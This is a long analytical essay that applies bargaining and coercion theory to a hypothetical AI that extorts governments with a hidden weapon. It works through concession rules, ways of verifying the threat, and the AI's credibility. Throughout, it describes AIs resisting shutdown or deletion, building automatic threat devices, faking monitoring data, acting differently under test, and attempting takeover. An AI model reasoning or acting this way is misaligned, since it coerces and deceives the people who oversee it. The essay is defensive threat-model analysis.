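Goldstein limits his argument to AIs of roughly human power because he thinks models of bargaining don't apply when one side is vastly stronger. People don't negotiate with the ants whose hill they step on, because the conflict costs people almost nothing. Slantchev (2014) shows in *National Security Strategy*, his lecture notes on the bargaining model, that even a side that is certain to lose can get something if beating it is costly. If winning would cost the stronger side a tenth of the prize, it should be willing to leave the weaker side up to a tenth to avoid the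 fight. As that cost approaches zero, the amount the weaker side can get also approaches zero.

In Mohseni's model, people dealing with an AI that cares nothing for them can stay as well off as they were before AI only while they have enough leverage. The share of its output that the AI would lose without human cooperation, plus the share people could destroy, must exceed the share of resources people need. The single-weapon AI is well inside this limit because it still depends on people, but both sources of leverage shrink if it becomes self-sufficient and more productive.

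### A simple rule for the target

The bargaining model shows that a deal is usually possible, but a government facing a particular demand needs to know whether to accept it. In Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a reprint of a 1959 lecture, the victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to accept the result or punish. A rough rule for the AI case needs five quantities:

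- w is the chance that the weapon works.
- r is the chance that the AI tries to use it if people refuse.
- a is the chance that the AI tries to use it even though people comply.
- D is the damage the weapon would do.
- c is the cost of the concession.

Refusing costs w × r × D on average. Giving in costs c for certain, plus w × a × D, because the AI may attack anyway. Giving in is therefore better only if

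w(r − a)D > c.

Suppose the weapon has a 50% chance of working and would do damage D if it did. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that the AI tries to use it if humanity refuses its demand, and a 10% chance if humanity gives in. The expected loss is then 0.15D from refusing, and 0.05D plus the value of the concession from giving in. Giving in is therefore better only if the concession is worth less than 0.1D.

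People are likely to disagree most about r, so it helps to work out how high r would have to be for giving in to be the better choice. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, used "critical risk" for the probability at which two choices look equally good. He was asking how strongly Soviet leaders would have to expect an American attack before they preferred to strike first. In the example above, the critical risk for a concession costing a twentieth of D is 20%. Anyone who thinks the AI is less likely than that to attack after a refusal should refuse.

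The gap between r and a matters as much as the size of the weapon. If the AI is just as likely to attack whether people comply or not, then r − a is zero, and so is the left side of the rule, however large D is. Even a weapon that could kill everyone would then give the AI no leverage, because complying would not make anyone safer. If complying made an attack more likely, for instance by helping the AI manage without human workers, people should refuse even a concession that would otherwise do them no harm.

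An AI that could make credible commitments would be a more effective extortionist. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that this ability helps with cooperation but also enables extortion. A believable promise to spare people who comply lowers a, and a believable threat to punish refusal raises r. Both widen the gap and make giving in more attractive.

### Patel and Shulman with numbers

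The rule also helps clarify the disagreement between Patel and Shulman. Patel thought governments would rather lose most of their people than completely lose power to an AI. Suppose they regard permanent loss of control as twice as bad as the weapon's damage, or 2D. A concession that raises the chance of losing control by five percentage points then adds an expected harm of 0.05 × 2D, or 0.1D, which is the break-even point at the odds used above.

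Shulman described a choice between certain death and a chance to go on. In the rule, this means the weapon is certain to work, and the AI is certain to use it if humanity refuses and certain not to if humanity complies. Giving in would then be justified even if it raised the chance of losing control by up to 50 percentage points.

| Assumptions | w | r | a | Highest cost worth paying | Highest worthwhile rise in the chance of losing control |
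|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman's choice | 1 | 1 | 0 | D | 50 points |
| Main example | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1D | 5 points |
| Weapon almost certainly works | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.18D | 9 points |
| AI more likely to punish refusal | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.25D | 12.5 points |
| Compliance brings no safety | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 points |

So someone can agree with Patel that losing control is worse than mass death and still agree with Shulman that leaders should stall, if the threat is nearly certain and the concession leaves a good chance of recovering. If leaders have more ordinary doubts about the threat, refusing, as Patel favors, looks much better.

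### Three demands

Suppose the AI wants $1 trillion and the weapon would kill a billion people. With the odds in the main example, paying prevents 100 million deaths on average, at $10,000 each. Rich countries routinely spend far more than that to save a life. But whether paying is worthwhile also depends on what the AI can buy. If the money raised the chance of losing control by one percentage point, that would add 0.02D of expected harm, and paying would still be worthwhile. If it bought the AI a private chip supply and a loyal workforce, the added harm could easily exceed the limit of 0.1D.

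**Computing power** is closer to Stalin's islands, because it could make the AI more capable and better able to make its next demand. If handing over a large cluster of chips raised the chance of losing control by ten points, the expected loss would be 0.2D, twice the limit. The terms of the transfer could change that figure a good deal. Fearon notes that concessions of this kind should lead to war only if even the smallest possible transfer causes a large jump in power. Computing power comes in small units, so people could offer a little at a time on machines they could still switch off. That would help less if a modest increase could suddenly give the AI important new abilities.

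**Freedom from interference.** The AI demands that people leave it alone, so the cost of giving in is whatever they could have achieved by interfering. If a shutdown would probably succeed, and leaving the AI alone would raise the chance of losing control from 10% to 40%, giving in would cost 0.6D, six times the limit. If copies of the AI had already spread so widely that a shutdown would reduce the chance only from 40% to 37%, giving in would cost 0.06D and be worth it. Agreeing not to interfere for a few days might cost very little, especially if people used the time to look for the weapon.

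States have complied with demands to stay away more often than with demands to give something up, so a demand to stay away may be the one people are most likely to accept. Accepting it could also do the most harm, if the AI uses the time it gains to become self-sufficient.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats the threat as a one-time event, but a concession may lead the same AI to make another demand or show other AIs that threats work. *Factors of extortion scenarios* similarly notes that simple models of extortion leave out the signals a response sends to others. People could add these effects to c, but they are hard to estimate and could be larger than everything else in it.

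The five quantities also affect one another. A deadlier weapon raises D but may lower r, because the AI needs workers, so doubling D may less than double the expected cost of refusing. A firm refusal might persuade the AI that its threat has failed, or that it has nothing left to lose. Besides accepting or refusing, people can stall, make a counter-offer, or try to disable the weapon.

Finally, people who agreed on every probability would still disagree about values, and more evidence about the weapon would not settle that disagreement. Someone who thinks an AI might rule humanity kindly could regard losing control as half as bad as the weapon's damage. In the main example, that person should accept a rise of up to 20 percentage points in the chance of losing control. Someone who cares mostly about future generations might regard losing control as ten times as bad as the damage, and should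 accept a rise of at most one point.

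## Judging whether the hidden weapon exists

The most people should concede rises in proportion to w, the chance that the weapon works. People might have little more than the AI's own claims from which to estimate w.

If the AI offers no proof that its weapon exists, people may think it is bluffing and refuse its demands, but if it does, they learn something about what to defend against, where to look and which of its helpers to arrest. Because of this demonstration dilemma, it is hard to tell whether an AI that refuses to prove its claim is bluffing or protecting a real weapon.

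Complete secrecy would make the weapon useless as a threat. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) opens with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet announced it. An American general who has never heard of the machine orders an attack.

### Why an announcement proves so little

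Fearon's point about statements that a bluffer can make without penalty applies to claims about weapons as well as claims about resolve. An AI without a weapon could announce that it has one, just as an armed AI could, so people learn very little from the announcement.

Ignoring an announcement can still be a terrible mistake. In July 1914, German leaders were secretly backing Austria's plans to crush Serbia. Fearon quotes the German foreign secretary predicting "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin because Russia had reason to give it whether or not it would fight, but Russia did fight.

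Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if sending it requires a sacrifice large enough that a weaker or less determined state might not want to send it. He lists five common ways states send such signals: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making statements that would lose a leader support at home if they proved false. The single-weapon AI has no troops or voters, and several of these signals show willingness to fight better than they show ability. The AI can prove its ability by doing something that would be impossible without the weapon. This doesn't have to involve much sacrifice, as long as a bluffer couldn't do the same.

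### When states reveal secret weapons

States face a similar choice with submarines, sensors and software. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) examine when a state gains by revealing a secret capability to a rival. The capability can't influence a rival that doesn't know about it, but revealing it may help the rival find a countermeasure. They conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it or if the rival would struggle to counter it.

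Their main case is the Cold War contest over submarines. James Holmes of the U.S. Naval War College recounts part of it in *Article Review 145*, a review of their work (Holmes, 2020). Soviet missile submarines at first had to sail fairly close to American shores. Later, as the West got better at hunting submarines and Soviet missiles gained range, the submarines stayed in protected waters near home. Any party that reveals its capabilities to make a threat should expect its target to adapt as well.

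By Green and Long's first test, an AI with only one weapon should keep it secret, because it has no other if people find it. An AI that could quickly make a replacement would lose less if its weapon were found. The result of the second test depends on the kind of weapon.

Green and Long also limit their argument to long peacetime competition, in which a state has years to benefit from looking strong. Holmes notes that the case for secrecy is stronger in a crisis. An AI that expects to coexist with people for years might therefore reveal a good deal about its weapon. An AI that expects engineers to shut it down within days has more reason to hide the details, but it also needs to convince people that the weapon exists before they act.

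### How much each kind of proof is worth

Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that an AI making this kind of threat has the weapon. On that estimate, 20 of 100 such AIs would be armed and 80 would be bluffing. The officials ask for partial disclosure, meaning evidence that would persuade a panel of scientists without revealing the weapon's location. If 60% of the armed AIs would provide convincing evidence and 15% of the bluffers could fake it, 12 armed AIs and 12 bluffers would pass. An AI that passes would therefore have a 50% chance of being armed.

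Bayes's rule multiplies the odds that the weapon is real by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the weapon is real than if it isn't. Here the ratio is 60% divided by 15%, or 4. If a real weapon would certainly work, passing the test raises w from 0.2 to 0.5. With the earlier chances of attack (30% after a refusal and 10% after compliance), the largest concession worth making rises from 0.04D to 0.1D.

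If the AI refuses to disclose anything, or its evidence fails to convince the panel, the chance that the weapon is real falls to about 11%, because this group would contain eight armed AIs and 68 bluffers. Some chance remains because an armed AI may have good reasons to keep quiet.

The table applies the same calculation to five kinds of proof. The ratios are guesses, and each row starts from 20%.

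| Kind of proof | Likelihood ratio | Chance the weapon is real | Main cost to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 1 | 20% | Almost none |
| Partial disclosure | 4 | 50% | Gives defenders a start |
| Confirmation by trusted inspectors | 20 | 83% | Outsiders learn what the weapon is and perhaps where |
| Limited use | 30 | 88% | May provoke retaliation and use up the weapon |
| Discovery by the target | 50 | 93% | May lose the weapon |

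**Partial disclosure** is the easiest way for the AI to give real evidence. Holmes suggests that a navy could convince others that its missile can hit ships from a certain distance without revealing the missile's technical data. But what a threatener chooses to show can mislead. Soviet warships looked invincible because they carried their missiles and antennas on deck, but the unimpressive-looking American ships had better missiles hidden in their hulls. Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure* that a state may reveal something to make its rivals spend money defending against a capability they only half understand. An AI could do the same to draw attention away from its real weapon.

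**Trusted inspectors** could confirm that the weapon exists without making everything public, but it would be hard to find people both sides trust. The AI would worry that the inspectors would reveal the weapon's location, and the public would worry that the AI had bribed or threatened them. Several teams chosen by rival governments would be harder to corrupt than one.

**Limited use** is the most dramatic proof, and in Sechser's data threats backed by a show of force succeeded much more often than others. But it doesn't show how much of the weapon remains. After Nagasaki, Japan had no way to check whether President Truman could carry out his threat to drop more atomic bombs. A third was only days from being ready, according to National Geographic (2020), though many people still believe that the United States had none left and that Truman was bluffing.

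**Discovery** of the weapon is the best evidence that it exists, because an AI that is trying to hide a weapon isn't exaggerating it. But the AI could have planted the evidence for people to find. In his interview with Patel, Shulman describes AIs that control the computers people use to monitor them and make everything look fine. Such AIs could just as easily fake signs of a weapon, so a physical object that investigators can examine is much stronger evidence than a file on a server.

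None of these percentages is quite w, because a weapon that exists may still fail. Holmes warns that a completely secret weapon tends to underperform if its owner never practises with it, and may not work at all. If inspectors leave officials 83% sure that the weapon exists, and it has a 70% chance of working, w is about 0.58.

### The debate over demonstrating the atomic bomb

In 1945 American officials had to decide whether to demonstrate a weapon they had not yet tested. At a meeting on May 31, the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the group rejected the idea because the bomb might be a dud and Japan might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area. A demonstration might also spoil the shock of the first attack.

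On June 11 a committee of scientists in Chicago argued for a demonstration anyway. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed exploding the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations. The United States could still use it against Japan later, perhaps after an ultimatum, if the United Nations and the American public approved. The scientists cared most about the world after the war. They thought a country that had secretly built such a weapon and used it without warning would have trouble persuading others to help abolish it.

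Franck and colleagues also saw that a demonstration would reveal a lot to other countries, which knew the basic physics but could only guess whether a bomb would work. They expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. They argued that if an international agreement was impossible, the United States might do better not to reveal the bomb for the time being. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

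On June 16, 1945, four senior physicists, including Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, told the government in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). Oppenheimer later said that the four "didn't know beans about the military situation". But an official U.S. Army history (1957) describes a poll of more than 150 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, in which about two thirds favoured a preliminary demonstration, either on a military target or in an uninhabited place.

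Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, chaired the committee that made the final recommendation. In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947), he recalled that even a successful test in New Mexico would not prove that a bomb would explode when dropped from a plane. He thought nothing would have hurt the effort to obtain a surrender more than a warning followed by a dud, and the United States had no bombs to waste. An AI with one weapon would have even more reason to worry, because a failed demonstration would make people think they had nothing to fear, and a successful one might leave it unarmed.

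Some people close to the project did not believe the bomb would work either. After a briefing on how it worked, Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, told the president it would never go off.

Even the destruction of Hiroshima did not convince everyone in Tokyo that the United States had an atomic bomb. According to *What Happened*, an account of the days after the attack, technical experts on a Japanese government committee insisted on August 7 that the bomb was not atomic. They thought American technology was not advanced enough, and that the Americans would not carry such an unstable device across the Pacific. Army and navy investigators who went to Hiroshima concluded that the bomb was atomic, because the damage looked different from that of conventional bombs. *Japan's Reaction*, a companion account, suggests that many officials continued to doubt American abilities until August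 9, the day of the Nagasaki bombing.

Nobody knows whether a demonstration in a desert would have ended the war. But the investigators who examined the site correctly judged what the Americans could do, which the experts reasoning from a distance failed to do. That is a good reason to send investigators whenever there is physical evidence to examine.

### Nuclear, cyber and biological weapons

Nuclear weapons are the easiest of the three to demonstrate. The threatener can set one off in a remote place, other countries can detect the explosion, and knowing that the bomb works does little to help them protect their cities from any that remain. But if the threatener has only one bomb, the demonstration uses it up.

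A cyber weapon is easier to use on a small scale, such as by briefly interrupting one service, but defenders can then look for the weakness and fix it, perhaps in every system that shares it. An AI that relied on a single flaw might therefore lose its weapon by demonstrating it. Shulman notes that the major intelligence agencies keep large stocks of undisclosed software flaws, and an AI with a similar stock could reveal a few and still have others to use.

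A contagious disease is the hardest weapon to demonstrate, because a release might not stay small. A contained demonstration might show that a pathogen is deadly without showing that it would spread around the world. Either kind of demonstration would give scientists something to study and a reason to start developing treatments.

In the interview, Patel imagines a harmless demonstration, an agent that turns everybody blue. That would be strong evidence that the AI could reach almost everyone, but not that it could kill them. It would also prompt health agencies worldwide to prepare for the next release. Shulman's argument assumes that the AI has already demonstrated its ability to kill most people. For a pandemic weapon, that demonstration may be one of the hardest parts of the plan.

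It is also hard to prove that a biological weapon does not exist. Shulman expects such weapons to need much less physical equipment than nuclear ones, which require facilities such as uranium mines and centrifuges. If a thorough search finds no such facilities, officials can be fairly confident that an AI has not built its own nuclear bomb, though it might still have stolen one. A search that finds no biological weapon should reassure them much less.

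### Whether known abilities are proof enough

An AI might not need to demonstrate anything if everyone already knew it could make the weapon. The AIs in Shulman's scenario are as skilled in the biosciences as the best humans, so a threat from one of them would deserve more attention than the same threat from a weaker model. Officials should start from an estimate higher than 20% that the weapon exists.

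However, an AI could know how to make a weapon without having one. The Soviet biological weapons program employed about 50,000 people, and Shulman thinks it did not develop very much with the technology of its day. He expects AI to do far better because the science would be much further along. Even so, someone or something would have to do the physical work, and the AI would have to keep that work secret.

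A more capable AI would also be better at faking evidence. Suppose its known abilities double the starting estimate to 40%, but also triple a bluffer's chance of faking a convincing partial disclosure, from 15% to 45%. Of 100 such AIs, 24 armed ones and 27 bluffers would now pass the scientists' test. The chance that the weapon is real would then be 47%, slightly lower than for the less capable AI that passed. The AI's claim alone would be more worrying than before, but the documents would be almost worthless as evidence, because they would raise the estimate only from 40% to 47%. Officials should therefore insist more strongly on physical proof when the AI is more capable.

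Officials could also underestimate an AI that has been hiding its abilities, as the experts in Tokyo underestimated the Americans.

### What to ask for and what to check

Officials should first check who sent the threat, since anyone with an email account can pretend to be a rogue AI and take the details from the news. They could ask the sender to prove that it controls the servers it claims to by doing something harmless on them at a time the officials choose. Meanwhile, the company that built the model can look for signs that someone has copied it or that it is running where it shouldn't be.

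If hoaxes are common, even a good test will let through more hoaxes than real threats. Suppose governments receive 1,000 threats and only one is real. A test that always recognizes the real threat and catches 99% of the hoaxes would still let through about ten hoaxes, so a threat that passes has only about a 9% chance of being real. A second test of the same quality would raise this to about 91%, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. Two panels of scientists reading the same documents might make the same mistake.

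Officials should then ask for evidence of the weapon itself, and choose the test themselves so that the AI can't prepare for it. They should not ask for the design, because a genuine one would be dangerous in the hands of anyone who saw it and wouldn't prove that the AI had made the weapon.

Investigators can look for evidence without the AI's help. Shulman suggests that an AI might use stolen money to hire people, including criminals, under false pretences. Their work would leave records of payments, deliveries and rental agreements, and some of them might talk if they learned what they had been working on. Investigators would need to keep their own notes and conversations off any computer that the AI might control, because otherwise it could follow the search and move the weapon.

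Before officials wait for proof that the weapon works, they should work out whether it could change their answer. With the odds of attack used earlier, even certainty that the weapon works would justify a concession worth at most 0.2D. If the AI demands a concession worth 0.6D, such as ending a shutdown that would probably succeed, officials should refuse no matter what the inspectors find, unless the findings also change their estimate of what the AI will do. They would still want to know whether the weapon is real, because people may need protection from it.

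False alarms also do harm. If governments shut down networks or evacuated cities whenever they received a threat, a hoaxer could do enormous damage with almost no effort. After several false alarms, officials might react too slowly to a real threat. An AI could even send some of the hoaxes itself, to wear officials down or learn how they check threats.

The opposite kind of impostor is a human group that has a real weapon and pretends to be an AI. Inspectors might confirm that the weapon exists while everyone is still wrong about who holds it. Threatening to destroy data centers would do little to deter such a group, and destroying them would leave the weapon intact.

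## Judging whether the AI would carry out its threat

Suppose inspectors have convinced everyone that the weapon exists and works. The AI demands that engineers stop shutting it down, and governments refuse. Killing a billion people at that point would not reverse the refusal and would probably hurt the AI badly. Officials who see this may decide that the AI won't use the weapon, and then the threat would not coerce them.

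In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) treats the doubt over whether the threatener would follow through as the main difficulty with threats of mutual harm. The threatener would rather not carry out the threat, before or after the target decides. But it has a reason to bind itself in advance, because it never has to act if the target believes it. If the threat fails anyway, both sides want a way out, though they may disagree about which one. Humanity therefore has to estimate r, the chance that the AI tries to use the weapon after a refusal, knowing that the AI wants that estimate to be high whatever it intends.

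### What the AI would lose

How much the AI would be harmed by losing its human workers depends on how many people it killed. An attack that killed one person in ten might leave most of the power grid working, while one that killed nine in ten would probably shut it down. The survivors would also have little reason to do work that kept the AI running.

Using the weapon would also remove the AI's protection. Governments that had held back from bombing data centers for fear of mass death would no longer have that reason for restraint, and the AI would have no other weapon to deter them. Any government still able to organize a retaliation would almost certainly do so.

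These losses may matter less to an AI than to a person. In his interview with Patel, Shulman points out that developers constantly create and destroy copies of an AI during training, so training probably leaves it with goals that don't depend much on any one copy surviving. Such an AI could accept the loss of most data centers if a copy survived somewhere with the means to rebuild. The single-weapon AI doesn't have those means. A copy on a hard disk does nothing until someone runs it, and killing most of humanity makes it less likely that anyone will.

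### How the answer changes as the AI needs people less

Shulman uses the word "seed" for the means to rebuild, which is equipment that can make more parts than it loses to decay and so gradually regrow a whole industrial economy. He considers this a very extreme technological demand, but thinks that once rogue AIs had seeds, nothing would stop them from using weapons of mass destruction against everything outside the seeds.

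If the AI still partly depends on people because it lacks a working seed, whether it would carry out its threat depends largely on how many workers it needs. If it needs only thousands, which is Cotra's figure, it could kill most people and still staff its power stations, provided it could choose who survived. Lee's figure is tens of millions, and the AI could hardly keep that many workers alive without also sparing the people around them.

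The threat becomes more believable as the AI depends less on people, but the AI also has less to gain from making it. An AI that needs nothing from people has little to bargain for and may attack without warning. Coercion is most useful to an AI that could survive carrying out its attack, but in poor shape, and would do much better with human cooperation. Officials trying to estimate r should therefore find out how many spare chips the AI has and whether its robots can repair a power line.

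An AI might also attack while it still depended on people. If it could finish what it wanted to do in a month, it wouldn't care that its processors would fail in a few years. Or it might underestimate how much it needed people. Schelling notes that a threatener may pretend to hold the mistaken belief that carrying out the threat would do it little harm. An AI might sincerely believe this, since nobody has ever run an industrial economy without people and it would have had no chance to test whether it could.

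### Automatic devices

One way to make a threat believable is to give up the power to call it off. Schelling cites Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a man who makes bombs for anarchists keeps explosives in his jacket and a hand on the detonator. The man says he can walk safely past the London police because they believe he would set off the explosives, and that merely having them would not protect him.

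Governments have tried to create the same impression. In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated "automatically". A 1949 Norwegian directive required officers to mobilize after an armed attack even without a government order, and to treat any order to stop as false. Schelling thinks it was mainly meant for discipline and morale, but an invader who knew about it would have had less hope of frightening the government into surrender.

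An AI is better placed than a state to build such a device. Norway's officers could have disobeyed, whereas an AI could leave the decision to a simple program with no way to negotiate or reverse it. Convincing people that it had done so would be harder. Schelling writes that the Soviet Union would always expect the United States to reconsider and find a way to give it what his children call "one more chance". People would likewise suspect an AI of keeping a hidden off switch, and it would have good reason to keep one. A device that needs no decision can also go off by mistake, for instance if an ordinary power cut registers as an attack, and that would harm the AI too.

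States can often visibly commit themselves to carrying out a threat. The United States kept about 7,000 soldiers in West Berlin, far too few to stop the Soviet army, but Schelling says they could die in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not end there. The AI has nothing comparable to put at risk. Its threat may also be vague enough to let it back down. The Western commitment to the whole of Berlin was vague, so when the wall went up in 1961, Western governments could decide that it did not oblige them to use force. An AI that threatens to punish "interference" could likewise decide that a particular act doesn't count.

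### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling called tactics like rocking the boat "the threat that leaves something to chance". His ideal version is a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day. If a certain number comes up, the box starts a total war, and the owner cannot turn the box off until the other side complies. The target's risk then no longer depends on whether the owner has the nerve to start the war.

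Schelling compares the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, and nobody standing on it knows exactly how likely they are to slip. Brinkmanship means deliberately stepping onto that slope while roped to an opponent. States can do this because they never fully control their decisions. Officials disagree, subordinates act on delegated authority, and radar operators see things that aren't there. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* adds that human emotions bring chance into bargaining, in ways that contradict the predictions of rational models.

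An AI has fewer of these natural sources of risk. It has no army to send into a limited war that might spread, and it may be able to wait and recalculate where a frightened general would act. But it could build something much like Schelling's box, which would work as a threat if people believed the AI had not rigged the wheel. It might also depend on hired accomplices or on copies of itself that don't all agree. Because AIs can behave unpredictably, people could also reasonably fear an attack the AI had not planned.

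This kind of threat also stays more credible after a refusal than an ordinary one does. An AI that threatens certain destruction and then does nothing appears to have been bluffing. But suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that the AI has set up a real device, and that a real device would have a 5% chance of going off each week. If nothing has gone off after one week, they should still think there is about a 49% chance that the device is real, and after ten weeks about 37%.

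### When a 5% chance is enough

Schelling works out how likely disaster has to be before a target should give in. Take the target's position after complying as zero, count what it gains by refusing and getting away with it as 1, and call the harm from the threatened act X. If the threatener would carry out the threat with probability π, refusing is worth (1 − π) − πX on average. Complying is better when

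π > 1/(1 + X).

A threat with a 5% chance of being carried out is enough to coerce the target if the harm is more than 19 times what the target would gain by refusing. At a 1% chance, the harm must be more than 99 times that gain, and at a 20% chance, more than 4 times.

In the earlier example, the AI demanded $1 trillion and had a weapon that would kill a billion people. If there were a 5% chance that it would carry out its threat, and complying brought complete safety, paying would cost $20,000 for each expected death prevented, which is still cheap. The result is different if the AI wants engineers to stop a shutdown, and stopping it would raise the chance of losing control by ten percentage points. If losing control is again twice as bad as the weapon's damage, D, the expected loss would be 0.2D from conceding and only 0.05D from refusing, so the engineers should refuse. With a 5% chance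 of attack, they should accept a rise of at most 2.5 points.

The limit falls further, from 2.5 points to 0.75, if the weapon has only a 50% chance of working and there is a 2% chance that the AI tries to use it even after people comply. By threatening a small chance of a huge harm, the AI can get money or a short delay, but people shouldn't grant it anything that puts control of the future at serious risk.

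The AI has its own reasons to prefer a small probability. Suppose it would gain 1 if people complied and lose Y if it used the weapon, and that there is a chance P that people will refuse whatever it threatens. By Schelling's reasoning the threat is worth making only if

π < (1 − P)/(PY).

If people refuse, the AI attacks with probability π. If it would lose 40 times as much by using the weapon as it hopes to gain from the threat, and there is a 20% chance that people refuse regardless, the threat is worth making only if π is below 10%. A 5% threat would qualify, while a threat of certain attack would lose the AI far more than it could expect to win. If the chance of refusal were 50%, π would have to be below 2.5%. That is too low to persuade a target that gives in only when π is at least 5%, so the AI would do better to make no threat.

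It also matters whether the 5% applies once or every week. Over ten weeks of refusal, a weekly 5% adds up to about 40%. If governments needed four weeks to agree, everyone would face a risk of about 19%, even if the governments meant to comply from the start. The AI would share that risk, so it would need a demand that people could meet quickly.

### Small steps

A threatener can also make a large threat more believable by breaking it into small ones. Schelling gives the example of a donor country that wants its aid spent properly. A threat to end all aid is hard to believe because ending it would hurt both countries. A threat to cut a little for each misuse is easier to believe, and after a few cuts the recipient learns to expect the next one. For the same reason, a landlord who wants tenants to leave may get further by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to throw them out.

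States can apply pressure in small steps, such as tariffs, blockades and limited strikes, but an AI whose only weapon kills on a vast scale has very few such options. If it also ran services that people relied on, it could withdraw them one at a time, but each withdrawal would give people a reason to replace the AI. The people it threatens have many more small steps available, such as delaying its chip deliveries and repairs.

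Shulman describes one scheme that gets around this. An AI could release a disease that kills after a delay and hold the only countermeasure, so that only those who surrendered would survive. This would largely solve the usual credibility problem, because the AI would already have released the disease and people would die unless it helped them. It would also have good reason to help those who agreed to work for it. In this respect the AI would be better placed than a nuclear state, which can't call a bomb back from a city that surrenders. But the AI would have to develop the countermeasure as well as the weapon, and people would have to trust it just after it had infected them. The scheme would also give scientists time and an urgent reason to find their own cure.

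### Reputation

A threatener may carry out a threat, even when doing so harms its own interests, so that others believe the next one. Schelling notes that an insurance company's threat to go to court is more convincing than a private citizen's, because the company has to think about all its future accident claims. The United States defended West Berlin partly because Soviet leaders would have doubted its promises everywhere else if it had backed down there.

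This motive is weak for an AI that expects a single confrontation with humanity as a whole. After the attack it would have a reputation for ruthlessness but no weapon left to threaten anyone with. The motive would be stronger for an AI that faced many targets in turn, with a weapon it could use against one at a time. Suppose the AI would lose 10 units by punishing the first country that refused, and gain 3 units each time a later target complied. If the punishment raised the chance that each later target complied from 20% to 70%, the AI would gain an extra 1.5 units per target on average. The gains would outweigh the loss if at least seven more targets followed.

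That reasoning can fail if everyone knows how many targets there are. The last target knows that the AI has nobody left to impress, so it has little reason to fear punishment, whatever the AI did earlier. The AI therefore gains little by punishing the target before it, and the same logic applies back to the first. An AI that expected an uncertain number of confrontations would avoid this problem. It might also care about the reputation of later AIs that shared its goals. Even so, it would start with less of a reputation than most states have.

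### Whether an AI could let people inspect its code

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he began studying commitment because of the idea that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. An AI seems unusually well equipped to bind itself, because it could in principle hand over its code and let people read what it would do if they refused its demands. Nobody can inspect a president's mind this way to see whether he would launch.

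In practice, inspectors would learn little from the AI's code. A large AI model is an enormous collection of numbers, and researchers can't work out its future decisions by reading them. A short program that controlled the weapon would be easier to understand, but inspectors would have to confirm that it was connected to the weapon and that nothing else could override it. To do that they would need access to the weapon, and the AI could lose the weapon by letting them near it.

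Engineers who have a copy of the model could instead place it in a simulated crisis, refuse its demands and see whether it carries out the threat. Shulman discusses using tests like this to uncover hidden bad behaviour. He expects a capable AI to look for signs that a situation is artificial, and suggests that researchers might alter its internal workings so that it believes the situation is real. In an ordinary safety test, a dangerous AI might behave well because it knows people are watching. An AI making a threat would want people to think it ruthless, so it might attack in a simulation even if it would never do so in reality. A copy that backs down is therefore more informative than one that attacks.

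Even a sound test applies only to the copy people examined. The AI making the threat could have changed since then, or it could be a different model. It may also control the computers engineers use for the test. An AI may therefore have fewer ways than a state to prove that it has bound itself to carrying out a threat, even though it has more ways to bind itself.

### An irrational attack, or an AI with nothing to lose

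An AI that depends on people usually has better options than attacking when they refuse its demand. If they have left it running, it can make a smaller demand, look for allies or wait until robots make it less dependent on human workers. Attacking would give up these options. Nuclear-armed states have had trouble making their threats believable even though they didn't rely on their victims for electricity, so a dependent AI with a single weapon should have even more trouble. An AI able to build such a weapon could presumably work this out, and so could the people it was threatening.

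This argument assumes that the AI has a future to protect. If humans will delete the AI when they refuse its demands, it will lose its workers and data centers whether or not it retaliates, so retaliating can't make its position much worse. Its threat is also more credible because the stakes are high and it has no army, factors that Downes and Glaser would count in its favour. Even with no shutdown under way, some AIs might feel pressed for time. Shulman suggests that an AI might prefer to attempt a takeover early rather than wait for a newer generation to replace it.

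An AI with nothing to lose would still need a reason to attack. Suppose it has a 2% chance of surviving if it does nothing and a 5% chance if it attacks, because the chaos might interrupt the shutdown. An AI that cared only about survival would attack to gain those three percentage points. An AI that put even a small value on human life, or wanted people to continue some project after it was gone, might not. An AI that had already committed itself by setting up an automatic device to carry out the threat might attack even if it gained nothing.

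The estimate of r should therefore depend heavily on what the AI would still have after a refusal. If people refuse a dependent AI's demands but leave it running, a few percent seems reasonable. If engineers are in the middle of deleting it, 30% is more reasonable, and a believable automatic device or a near-complete seed would raise the estimate further.

Governments have some control over whether the AI would carry out its threat. Xenophon, a Greek commander whom Schelling cites, left his enemies an escape route when he attacked a hill, so that they would not have to fight to the death. Officials could likewise refuse a demand without starting to delete the AI, or promise to store its weights, the numbers that make up the model, instead of erasing them. If the AI believed the promise, it would have something to lose by attacking.

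## Checking how AI systems have behaved when they held leverage

The estimates of r so far come from reasoning about what the AI would gain or lose by attacking. Researchers have also given real AI systems leverage over a person or a rival and recorded what the systems did with it.

### The blackmail experiments

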